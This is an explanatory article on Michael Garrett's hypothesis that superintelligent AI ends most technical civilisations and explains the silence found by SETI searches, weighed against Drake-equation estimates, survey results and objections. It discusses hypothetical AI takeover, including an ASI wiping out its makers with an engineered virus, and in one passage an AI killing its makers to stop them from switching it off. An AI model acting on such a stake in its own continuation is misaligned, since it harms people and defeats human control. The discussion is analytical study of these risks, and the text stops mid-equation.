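# Michael Garrett's argument that superintelligent AI may be the Great Filter

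## Michael Garrett and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Michael Garrett is a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly means looking for artificial radio or light signals from other stars. He argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, may destroy most technical civilisations within a couple of centuries, before they settle a second planet. Few civilisations would then be transmitting at any one time, which could explain why nobody has found one. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, presents this as a hypothesis linking the pace of AI to the results of existing searches, and reports no new observations.

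### Garrett's career and SETI work

Garrett did his doctorate at Jodrell Bank, the University of Manchester's radio observatory, from 1986 to 1990. His thesis was on the gravitational lens 0957+561, a distant quasar that appears twice in the sky because the gravity of a galaxy in front of it bends its light along two paths. Much of his work since has been in very long baseline interferometry (VLBI). Radio telescopes hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart observe the same object together, and a computer combines their signals into an image about as sharp as one from a single dish as wide as the distance between them. Garrett joined the Joint Institute for VLBI in Europe (JIVE) in 1996, according to Academia Europaea's *Michael Garrett*, and ran it from 2003 to 2007. He then directed ASTRON, the Dutch institute for radio astronomy, until 2016.

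The Royal Society's *Professor Mike Garrett FRS* credits him with developing wide-field VLBI, which images much more of the sky around a target than ordinary VLBI does. At ASTRON he was responsible for the final design and construction of LOFAR, a telescope made up of thousands of simple low-frequency antennas across Europe. He returned to Manchester in 2016 as the first Sir Bernard Lovell professor and director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in May 2024. He said in the University of Manchester's *Outstanding Manchester scientist elected as Fellow of the Royal Society* (2024) that the election partly reflected how much SETI had grown over the previous decade.

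Garrett appears to have since given up the directorship. The University of Manchester advertised for a new director from January 2026 in *Professor & Director of Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics*, and the centre's staff list, *People*, lists Keith Grainge as director and Garrett only as Lovell professor. Garrett's Royal Society profile and University of Manchester research page still list him as director.

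His SETI papers are mostly about how much a search covers. Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded search, had examined 1,327 nearby stars for radio signals. A radio telescope picks up everything in the patch of sky it points at, so the same recordings also cover the other stars in each patch. In 2020 Garrett, with Bart Wlodarczyk-Sroka and Andrew Siemion, extended the survey to those stars. The survey found nothing, but such a null result still limits how common or how bright transmitters can be. Including more stars tightens the limit on how common they are, although for the distant stars it applies only to powerful transmitters.

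In 2023 he and two colleagues simulated how the radio leakage from Earth's mobile-phone masts would look from nearby stars. He draws on that work in the AI paper, saying that leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from the Sun's near neighbours. Since 2017 he has also argued for radio searches that cover the whole sky at once, because he thinks SETI researchers focus on sensitivity and bandwidth and tend to overlook field of view. If transmitters are few, a telescope with a narrow view will nearly always be pointing somewhere else. Garrett therefore thinks present instruments could easily miss signals that exist, although his AI argument explains the lack of signals by extinction.

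Garrett writes about AI as an astronomer, not as an AI researcher. Nearly all his positions have been in radio astronomy, and he relies on others, including Stephen Hawking, the historian Yuval Harari and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for the claim that ASI would be dangerous. However, the Royal Society lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among his subjects, and he currently searches for anomalies in large astronomical data sets.

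### The Fermi paradox, the Great Silence and the Great Filter

Garrett wants to solve the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The argument owes more to the astronomer Michael Hart, who published it in 1975. Hart started from the fact that there are no extraterrestrial visitors on Earth. A civilisation whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in something like a million or two years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If even one civilisation had set out long ago, it should have arrived by now. Hart concluded that there are probably no others. Most people who discuss the paradox don't go that far, and see it as a tension between the many opportunities the galaxy seems to offer for intelligent life and the absence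 of any sign of it.

In 1983, the astronomer and novelist David Brin named the observational side of the puzzle the Great Silence. The term covers both the absence of visitors and astronomers' failure to find any technosignature, which is any observable trace of technology, such as a narrow-band radio transmission, a laser pulse or the waste heat of a huge structure. Garrett mostly uses this term, and it suits his argument better than Hart's version does because he has to explain why searches have found nothing.

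The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter in a 1998 essay. Lifeless matter has to pass through many steps before it becomes a lasting civilisation that spreads among the stars: a suitable planet, a first self-copying molecule, complex cells, animals with large brains, technology, and then expansion. If the galaxy has had ten billion suitable planets and none has completed every step, the chance that any one planet does so is probably not much above one in ten billion. The filter is whatever makes that chance so small, whether a single almost impossible step or several difficult ones. Garrett defines it more strictly than necessary, as a universal and "insurmountable" barrier. Hanson's reasoning requires only that the chances of passing each step multiply to something very small.

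The filter's position matters for our future. If the hard step was the origin of life, or the first complex cell, then our ancestors passed it long ago and the empty sky is not a bad sign for us. If the early steps are easy, life on many planets must have reached roughly our stage, and nearly all of it must have failed afterwards. The data scientist Mark Bailey (2023) writes in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* that "the easier it is for life to evolve, the bleaker our future becomes." Fossils on Mars, or microbes in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, would therefore be bad news, because they would make it less likely that the filter is behind us.

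Any filter that lies ahead has to stop nearly every civilisation. A danger that ended nine in ten would hardly help explain the Fermi paradox, since the tenth could go on to fill the galaxy. AI could therefore be the filter only if almost any technical species would meet the danger, whatever its biology or politics, and almost none would survive it. Showing that AI might destroy humanity would not be enough to establish this.

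### The Drake equation

To get from a story about extinction to a prediction about the sky, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in the early 1960s. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are now sending detectable signals:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

- R* is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy.
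- f_p is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- n_e is the average number of planets, in each such system, with conditions fit for life.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life does begin.
- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence arises.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable across interstellar distances.
- L is the average time for which a civilisation sends detectable signals.

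The first six factors multiplied together give the number of new signalling civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by their average lifetime gives the number present at once, just as a hotel that takes in ten guests a day for three nights each has thirty guests staying.

Astronomers can estimate the first three factors reasonably well. Earth is the only known example for f_l, f_i and f_c, and they have no complete example for L because humanity's signalling period has not ended.

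A filter behind us makes f_l, f_i or f_c tiny, and N is then small however long civilisations last. Garrett's filter shortens L instead. He assumes that other technical civilisations do arise in the Milky Way, so in his account N is small because L is short. L counts the years in which a civilisation emits detectable signals, which can end because the civilisation dies out or because its technology changes. The equation gives the same N either way, and Garrett's papers of 2025 and 2026 explain the silence without any extinction.

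### Earlier proposals that AI is the filter

Garrett credits two earlier works with proposing AI as a Great Filter, though only one of them really fits that description.

The other is a 2021 conference paper by the computer scientist Michael Bennett, *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*. Bennett explains the silence by arguing that the more tightly a sender compresses a signal, the more it resembles random noise, so a far more capable intelligence could be transmitting constantly and we would mistake its signals for static. He thought a superintelligent AI would be hard to understand, and therefore hard to control, for much the same reason. His explanation does not require civilizations to die out, which makes it closer to Garrett's later papers than to the one that cites it.

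Bailey's essay does propose AI as the filter. He teaches at the National Intelligence University and wrote it to persuade American intelligence agencies to take extinction risks more seriously. He reaches AI largely by elimination, first arguing that the filter lies ahead of us. If life very rarely began, he argues, Earth would be a special planet, which goes against the Copernican principle that we should assume our planet is typical. This seems to be more an assumption that Earth is typical than an argument for it. Observers can arise only on planets where life began, so they will all find life at home whether it is common in the galaxy or extremely rare. Bailey makes a closely related point about asteroids when he notes that no one could ever find the crater of an impact that had sterilised the Earth, so the geological record understates the danger. He does not apply this reasoning to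 the origin of life.

Bailey also uses the doomsday argument, which he takes from the philosopher John Leslie. Suppose you are about the 60 billionth human, and history will contain either 100 billion people or a quintillion. If your place in the birth order is like a random draw, such an early number is far more likely in the short history. Starting from even odds, Bailey calculates that the long history has about a one in a thousand chance. His calculation uses a hundred trillion people instead of the quintillion he names, which would give about one in ten million. He acknowledges a dispute over who should count as an observer in such a calculation. Even if the argument works, it supports an early end from any cause and gives no special support to AI as the cause.

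Bailey makes a stronger case when he rules out natural disasters. He cites a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even the higher figure gives a risk of only about 1.4 per cent over two centuries. If other inhabited planets are roughly as safe as ours, asteroids and volcanoes cannot explain why nearly every civilisation would end soon after inventing radio.

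The remaining candidates are dangers a species creates for itself. Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for people to respond to. Nuclear weapons are difficult to build, governments control them to some extent, and humanity has lived through the Cold War. He reasons that a filter should act faster than an intelligent species can adapt. AI seems to him a better candidate because it is spreading quickly and its makers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

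Bailey bases his account of how AI would do the damage on the "second species" argument, which he takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Advanced AI would in effect be another intelligent species on Earth, and the Neanderthals, the last such species to live alongside humans, disappeared. Bailey uses two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to answer the objection that a machine need not share our appetite for conquest. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want what we want. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources, power and their own survival, which can bring two species into conflict. Self-improvement is another of these means, so an AI that could rewrite its own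 code might quickly surpass human ability. Bailey also considers an AI that outlives its makers and moves through space, extinguishing any biological species that reveals itself. He acknowledges that no astrobiological evidence supports AI as the filter, and he recommends considering a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research.

All this gives reasons to fear a powerful AI on one planet, but much less reason to think that nearly every civilisation would fail to avoid the danger. Bailey writes out the Drake equation but puts no numbers into it, and he does not test the idea against any search for signals.

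Garrett took up the question the same year, in a paper for the 2023 International Astronautical Congress. His preprint, which went online in the spring of 2024, still has the congress paper code at the foot of each page. In it, Garrett thanks a referee and cites web pages he consulted as late as February 2024, so it is a revision of the congress version. He published the final version, which is five pages long, in *Acta Astronautica* in June 2024.

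His main addition is a race between AI and space settlement. A civilisation with self-sustaining settlements on several worlds could lose one to an AI disaster and survive, perhaps learning from it. ASI is therefore a filter only if it arrives before such settlements exist. Garrett thinks it usually will, because computing advances much faster than spaceflight. The race also sets an upper limit on L. With a value for L, he could estimate how many civilisations should be signalling now and compare that number with survey results, which Bailey had not done.

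## How the argument gets from AI to a lack of alien signals

### Two ways AI could end a civilisation

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise and that each develops AI, and later ASI, early in its technical history. He gives little argument for either assumption. For the second, he extrapolates from Earth. He cites Harari's remark that nothing in history has prepared humanity for superintelligent machines, thinks the same should hold for biological civilisations everywhere, and expects all of them to badly misjudge how AI will affect them.

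He then describes two ways in which a civilisation could end. In the first, which doesn't require superintelligence, rival groups build AI into their weapons and into the systems that decide how to respond to an attack. These systems decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is a global nuclear war, which would destroy both the machines and their makers. In the second, ASI arrives and no longer depends on the species that built it. Living things need energy and space, so a machine concerned with computational efficiency might treat them as a nuisance and get rid of them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

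The war is less convincing as a filter, because the catastrophe has to be final and some people might survive a war and rebuild. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, points out that a collapse followed by a recovery makes almost no difference on these timescales. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a species there could have collapsed and recovered a thousand times and still have reached us long ago.

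Garrett also considers whether people could survive by merging with machines. He thinks this unlikely, because he can't see what AI would gain from it in the long run. Bodies need complicated maintenance, process information slowly, decline with age and cope badly with harsh environments. But this assumes that the AI would decide whether to merge. If people had begun merging with machines before ASI existed, ASI might develop out of the hybrids, and there would be no separate AI to refuse the merger.

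### The race with space settlement

Garrett argues that a civilisation usually develops superintelligent AI before it can settle other planets. He cites predictions that AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades and possibly centuries. He attributes this gap to the physical constraints on settlement, which include limits on energy and materials, the effects of space on the body, and the difficulty of supplying and governing a distant colony. AI development depends mostly on computation and data, and in theory AI can improve itself with almost no physical constraints. Garrett expects the same order of events in every technical civilisation.

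Garrett also says that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets, which weakens his case somewhat. AI might be able to speed up settlement well before it could destroy a civilisation. Whether a civilisation settled other planets in time would then depend on how long it had between those two points, which Garrett doesn't estimate.

Garrett concludes that if the disaster has to come before settlement, L is about 100 to 200 years. He doesn't derive this figure. It seems to be a rough estimate of the time between a species' first radio transmitters and its first lasting settlement elsewhere, based on human progress so far and a guess about the rest. In his conclusions he allows "a few hundred years".

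He then puts L into the Drake equation. For the three astronomical factors together he uses 0.1, from the astrophysicist Nikos Prantzos. For the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, he also uses 0.1, a value he describes as highly optimistic. This gives

$$N = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

In other words, one new signalling civilisation appears in the galaxy every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, one or two exist at any time. A second one would probably be tens of thousands of light years from us.

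### What radio searches have found

Garrett compares this with the failure of SETI surveys to find alien signals. The best known of these surveys is Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with $100 million committed over ten years and searched 692 stars before expanding to 1,327. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, describe the first signal to pass every check the team had at the time. It seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The team later found similar signals in recordings made with the telescope pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the signal came from human technology.

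Later searches have covered many more stars. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) covers 70,857 stars observed with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search picked up about 106 million narrowband signals, which span a very small range of frequencies and which no known natural source can produce. Software identified 99.5 per cent of them as interference, people checked the rest by eye, and all of them turned out to come from human technology. Margot calculates, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that this search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to point at Earth all the time and appear more than 2,000 times as powerful as the former planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico.

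Garrett has since helped recount the Breakthrough Listen stars. His 2020 recount used a star catalogue and found 288,315 stars, but catalogues miss stars that are faint, distant or crowded together. Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, used a model of the Milky Way instead and estimated that 1,229 of the survey's pointings covered about 6.18 million stars. They conclude that at most about one star system in 100,000 within roughly 8,000 light years has a powerful transmitter that is on nearly all the time.

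Modern transmitters on Earth often spread their power over many frequencies, and software that looks for narrow tones would miss them. The newest null result, from Croft (2026), *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, therefore comes from a search for any unexplained radio emission from stars within about 330 light years. Of 51 secure matches between a star and a radio source, 50 were natural emitters of known kinds. The other source did not line up with its star and is probably a background object. But Croft calculates that the survey could typically detect radio leakage like Earth's only out to about a quarter of a light year. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so the survey would have missed an exact copy of our civilisation around any of the stars it covered.

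Star counts can also make a search look more thorough than it was. Margot added 10,000 artificial signals to his data, and his software recovered 94 per cent of them. He then imitated a widely used method that averages successive measurements. A transmitter's frequency appears to drift as its planet turns and orbits, and averaging blurs a drifting signal. The method recovered about 25 per cent of signals with a moderate drift and only 6 per cent of those with the fastest drift. Some searches are also unfinished. Anderson (2025), in *SETI@home*, describes a few hundred candidate signals found in 14 years of Arecibo recordings. Astronomers are now checking these candidates with the FAST telescope in China.

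Garrett's point about narrow fields of view matters a great deal when there are only one or two civilisations to find. The Green Bank beam in Margot's search was 8.9 arcminutes wide, less than a third the width of the full Moon. Covering the sky would take about 2.4 million such beams. Margot observed 151 targets, which covered roughly one part in 16,000 of the sky.

Arrays of small dishes can cover more of the sky at once than a single large dish. MeerKAT in South Africa has 64 dishes, each 13.5 metres across, and a computer can combine their signals to examine 64 targets within their field of view at the same time. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*, report more than 1.2 million of these observations since 2022, all made while other astronomers were using the telescope. The system adds about 29,000 new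 stars a month. Garrett thinks arrays used in this way still fall well short of the all-sky view he wants. According to MacMahon and Czech, engineers are setting up two receivers that work without a dish, one at the Allen Telescope Array in California and one at Westerbork in the Netherlands. These collect far less of a faint signal than a dish does, so they suit a search for rare but very bright transmitters.

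### Whether the silence supports a short lifetime

A short L is consistent with the null results, as Garrett says (his conclusions use "not inconsistent"), but so is a very long one. If the limit of one star system in 100,000 from Mason and colleagues holds across a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the galaxy could still contain a million powerful transmitters. A million civilisations corresponds to an L of 100 million years in Garrett's formula. The radio surveys can't distinguish that from an L of 200 years, and their limits are looser for weaker transmitters. Garrett's point about narrow fields of view doesn't favour a short L either, because telescopes that would probably miss two civilisations would probably also miss a hundred.

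The figure of 100 to 200 years therefore comes entirely from Garrett's account of AI and space settlement. The figure is consistent with the lack of alien signals, but this adds almost no support for his account.

N also depends on the optimistic value of 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the right value were one in a million, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilisations on average, even if each lasted a million years. That would explain the lack of signals without AI or anything else destroying civilisations.

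Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, go further and argue that the paradox arises only because people put single numbers on factors they know very little about. In their made-up example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then less than one in $10^{43}$. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilisations about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

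They then treated the real Drake equation in the same way. They used a range of 100 to 10 billion years for L. The origin of life had by far the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because its chemistry is so poorly understood that life could be nearly inevitable or almost impossible. Before they took the silence into account, the average N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52 per cent chance that N was below 1.

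When they did, a search of 1,000 stars that found nothing raised the 52 per cent to 53. The fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raised it to 99.6 per cent. An observation like this mostly changes the estimates that were initially least certain. The median estimate for how often life begins fell by a factor of at least 7, and in one version by $10^{37}$, while the median for L fell by at most about half and stayed above 400,000 years. On this analysis, the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

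The result depends on how uncertain the origin of life is. Sandberg and colleagues chose the 50 orders of magnitude themselves. When they used other researchers' published estimates instead, the chance that N was below 1 was 30 per cent. They also say their conclusion about L could change if the uncertainty about the early steps were less than seven orders of magnitude. Someone with good reason to think that life and intelligence are common should therefore be more worried about L. Garrett doesn't give such a reason, and uses 0.1 because astronomers often assume it.

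### How universal the filter must be

Suppose that civilisations do arise as often as Garrett's numbers imply. One per century for ten billion years makes about 100 million so far.

A small number of exceptions would change the result considerably. Let a share q of civilisations escape, either by settling other worlds in time or by keeping control of their AI, and suppose, purely for illustration, that these go on signalling for 10 million years. The rest last 150 years, the middle of Garrett's range. Then

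$$N = 0.01 \times [(1-q) \times 150 + q \times 10{,}000{,}000]$$

If no civilisation escapes, N is 1.5. If one in 1,000 escapes, N is about 100, and almost all the civilisations transmitting at any given time are long-lived ones. N falls to about 2.5 only if as few as one in 100,000 escape.

Even this would leave the Fermi paradox unsolved. If one in 100,000 of 100 million civilisations survived, there would have been a thousand survivors over the history of the galaxy, and Bostrom argues that a single one interested in expanding would be enough to fill it. The radio surveys could easily have missed a hundred civilisations, or many thousands, but the absence of settlers is much harder to explain. On Garrett's numbers, AI would have to have stopped practically all of the 100 million, or at least every one that would have expanded.

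Bostrom's examples of existential risks included a superintelligence with destructive goals 15 years before Bailey's essay. He says a technology can be a filter of this kind only if nearly every advanced civilisation discovers it and almost none survive the discovery. AI meets the first condition fairly well, since it is useful long before it is dangerous and any species with computers would have reasons to develop it. The second condition is much harder to meet. Garrett relies on the slow pace of space settlement and the difficulty of regulating AI, but his evidence for both comes from one planet, where the disaster hasn't happened. A species with a single government, or with a second habitable planet close by, might survive.

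Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, shows how a technology could destroy nearly everyone without being especially likely to do so in any one year. Sotos, a physician, supposes that E people are each able to end civilisation with an engineered organism, and that each has a small chance P of doing it in a given year. The chance that the civilisation survives for y years is

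$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

and half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a rough guide to E, Sotos searched the medical literature and counted about 180,000 people with at least five publications on genetic techniques over eight years. With that many people, half of all civilisations would end within a century even if each person's chance of causing it were only about 1 in 26 million per year. The number of survivors halves again with every further period of the same length, so after 80 periods only about one civilisation in $10^{24}$ is left.

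Garrett's filter has far less time to work, because AI has to destroy a civilisation before that civilisation settles a second world. For only one in 100,000 to survive 150 years, the annual risk of destruction would have to be about 7 per cent, and higher still if AI arrived late in that period. Sotos can assume a lower risk because it continues indefinitely. This requires E and P to stay the same, but a civilisation that found a reliable defence could bring E close to zero and last for a very long time. A few such civilisations would have the same effect as the escapees in the example above.

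Sotos also expects nearly every civilisation to develop the dangerous biotechnology before it spreads to other planets, since any evolved species will have genetic diseases that it wants to cure. If L is short, biotechnology would explain it about as well as AI does, and we can't tell from the lack of signals which explanation is right.

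## Whether an AI that destroyed its makers would be visible

The main objection to AI as the Great Filter is that an ASI that killed its makers would still be there afterwards, whereas an engineered disease that killed off a whole species would leave a planet with nobody on it. The ASI might also spread through the galaxy more easily than its makers could have. The absence of a machine civilisation would then be just as hard to explain as the absence of a biological one. This objection is more than a decade older than Garrett's paper.

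### The objection

Gregory Lewis made the case in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. UFAI means unfriendly AI, or AI whose goals turn out badly for people. Lewis took the point from an aside by Hanson, who warned that some future disaster might stop humanity from making visible use of the resources around it. Hanson added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Lewis also credits Katja Grace with a much more detailed discussion a couple of years earlier.

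The aside follows from how Hanson defines the filter. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) asks what stops dead matter from becoming "expanding lasting life". Machines that settle one star after another would seem to qualify, and if so, they have passed the filter even if their makers are gone. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) counts more than $10^{20}$ visible stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds by at least 20 powers of ten. If even a tenth of it, or two powers of ten, still lies ahead of us, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is below 1 per cent. An ASI that killed us and then spread would have started such a wave, so it can't be the reason that chance is so low.

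Lewis noticed that this creates a conflict between two common beliefs, that many civilisations reach our stage and that AI usually destroys them. If both were true, there should be many expanding AIs, and we should either see them or have been wiped out by one already. Since neither has happened, either few civilisations have reached our stage or something other than an expanding AI stops most of them. Neither possibility would mean that AI is safe. In Lewis's example, a planet might have one chance in a googol ($10^{100}$) of producing intelligent life, and that life might still have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. One commenter replied that people around the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, had always thought that unfriendly AI made the Great Filter harder to explain.

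In the Centauri Dreams blog post *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), the science writer Paul Gilster accepts that Garrett's window of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilisations, but says that the activities of the machines that replaced them should also show up in searches.

Two details of Garrett's argument make the objection harder for him to answer. He expects several difficulties to slow human settlement, but machines would avoid most of them, so an ASI would not necessarily spread as slowly. An ASI that killed its makers for their energy and space would also have a reason to go on to other stars, where there is far more of both.

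### How far such an AI could have spread

The galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross it in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Garrett's numbers imply that about 100 million civilisations have arisen so far, and all but the latest 100,000 would have had time for such a crossing.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates what such a journey would cost. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, imagines a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is

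$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

which is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, or nine hours of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre in space near Earth. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Nobody has built a machine that can do this, and the estimate leaves out the energy lost in launching the probe and whatever it needs to slow down. But these costs would have to be many thousands of times larger to matter to a civilisation that could build such probes at all.

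Whether we would see the machines depends on what they did. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classed civilisations by how much energy they use, with Type II using the output of a whole star and Type III that of a whole galaxy. Because energy is conserved, a structure that absorbs starlight has to give off the same amount of energy, mostly as heat, and one at about the temperature of Earth would glow in the mid-infrared. A galaxy with a Type III civilisation should therefore look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

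Ivliev cites a 2015 survey called G-HAT, in which Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for such galaxies in data from the infrared satellite WISE. They found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, which is good evidence against AIs that do so. It is much weaker evidence against an AI that uses one star in a thousand, or that sends out probes and leaves the stars alone, because the extra heat would be too small a share of the galaxy's light for the survey to detect.

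### Whether the machines would die too

Garrett partly anticipates the objection. He describes a post-biological civilisation, machines that have replaced or outlived their makers, as "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and able to spread through the galaxy despite the long travel times. He notes that astronomers have found no sign of Type II or Type III civilisations. He infers that such civilisations are extremely rare or do not exist, and sees this as further support for a filter that stops technical civilisations within a few centuries. In his conclusions, the disaster ends both the biological and post-biological civilisations.

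This reasoning is close to circular. Garrett has to explain the machines' absence, but he uses it as evidence that they perish. They would also be absent if nobody else had ever built them. He describes only one way they could perish, a nuclear war before AI becomes superintelligent. An ASI that released a virus would have no obvious reason to die afterwards.

The war does answer the objection, since it leaves nothing behind to spread. But then the filter is nuclear war triggered by AI, and most of what Garrett says about superintelligence becomes unnecessary.

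Alternatively, an AI might become able to kill its makers before it can survive without them. Designing a virus might be easier than running mines, power stations and chip factories with no people in them. An AI that misjudged this would destroy its makers and then stop working when the electricity failed. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that an ASI would still need biological support, but a less capable AI might still be able to kill its makers. But for this to be the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation would have to end this way, and an AI clever enough to plan the attack might well also see that it should wait.

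In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), Darren Dougan proposes that the filter is falling population. He expects machines to take over more work as people become fewer, but thinks they will always remain tools and will stop operating once their makers are extinct. He also concludes that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. Consciousness seems irrelevant here, since a probe that can mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself will spread whether or not it has experiences.

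Self-copying probes also change the timing that Garrett's argument depends on. The space engineer Alex Ellery points out in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that a filter which comes after the invention of such probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, because the probes carry on without their makers. To explain the paradox, AI would have to destroy each civilisation before anyone launched a working self-copying probe, and such a launch could come well before the first self-sustaining settlement. The AI would also have to launch no such probes itself.

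### Whether the machines would stay at home or keep quiet

An ASI might survive and not want to leave its planet. One commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes direct control of its own reward signal and has no further use for the outside world. Such an AI could kill its makers to stop them from switching it off, then stay on one planet indefinitely.

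An AI could destroy its makers and then never leave its home system. But under the instrumental convergence thesis, most AIs would still want more resources and security after their makers were gone. Even a wireheaded AI that wanted its reward to continue for as long as possible would need to protect itself from asteroids and the ageing of its star. The reply therefore works only if AIs ambitious enough to exterminate a species almost never expand beyond their home system.

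Sergey Popov proposed a version without extinction in May 2026. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage and hand their largest decisions to AI. The AI then sees no good reason to expand across the galaxy, because the old motives were mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might not want an empire but thinks it would want backups. He writes the condition for sending them as

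$$pV > c$$

where p is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny for a civilisation that can build cheap probes, even a small p should be enough. A civilisation that turned inward and spent nearly all its resources on computing could still spare the energy for a few probes.

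The formula leaves out the danger from the backups. A copy 50 light years away takes a century to answer a message, and over millions of years it might develop different goals and become a rival. An AI that had just replaced its makers might take this risk seriously. Ivliev recommends strict limits on copying and a way to shut each probe down, but he can't show that these would keep working for that long. His better argument is that Popov's explanation has to hold for every civilisation. If a few valued backups, or wanted to study other living planets, they could have sent probes across a large part of the galaxy by now.

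Ivliev's own view also weakens the original objection, though, because he expects expanding machines to be small, use little power and spend long periods dormant, so a survey for waste heat would miss them. He thinks old machines should still have reached the Solar System if anyone nearby had built them, and he takes the lack of any known artefact as evidence that nobody did. Yet he also says that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. The Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits could all hold small inactive objects that nobody has noticed. The claim that an AI should be visible is therefore much safer for one that takes apart stars than for AIs in general.

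He places the filter before the point at which AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself away from its home planet, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. AI could still stop civilisations from reaching it, so Garrett's hypothesis remains possible in that form. The AI would have to do its damage while it still depended on a planet full of people, or destroy itself along with them.

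There is also a reply that lets the machines expand as much as they like. If they travel at almost the speed of light, the light that shows them coming arrives only slightly before they do. From a distance of d light years, at a fraction β of light speed, the warning time in years is

$$d\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Machines travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed from 100,000 light years away would arrive about 100 years after the light from their departure. At a tenth of light speed, they would arrive 900,000 years after it. Very fast expansion would therefore be almost impossible to observe, and anyone the machines had not yet reached would probably see no sign of them.

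This explains why we don't see an expansion in progress, but not why Earth is still here if 100 million civilisations have had the chance to start one. Some selection effect is unavoidable, because people can only ask the question on a planet that no AI has used up. But another commenter in the same discussion argues that if expanding civilisations were common, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have arisen early, before others had taken the available planets. Earth, however, formed when the galaxy was already billions of years old. The commenters disagreed on how to reason about this, and it remains confusing.

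### Garrett's later explanation

Garrett (2025) offers a different answer in *Blink and you'll miss it*, in which the machines survive but we can't detect them. He starts from the idea that a search can find only technology its instruments can recognise. A civilisation may last for millions of years but use such technology for only a small part of that time. He calls this part the detection window, $\tau_d$, and uses it in place of L in the Drake equation.

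The astronomer Carl Sagan had suggested in 1973 that a civilisation a thousand years ahead of ours might already be undetectable. Garrett ties the length of the window to the speed of technological progress instead of choosing a fixed number. He represents a civilisation's technical level by K and assumes that it grows exponentially from a starting level $K_0$:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

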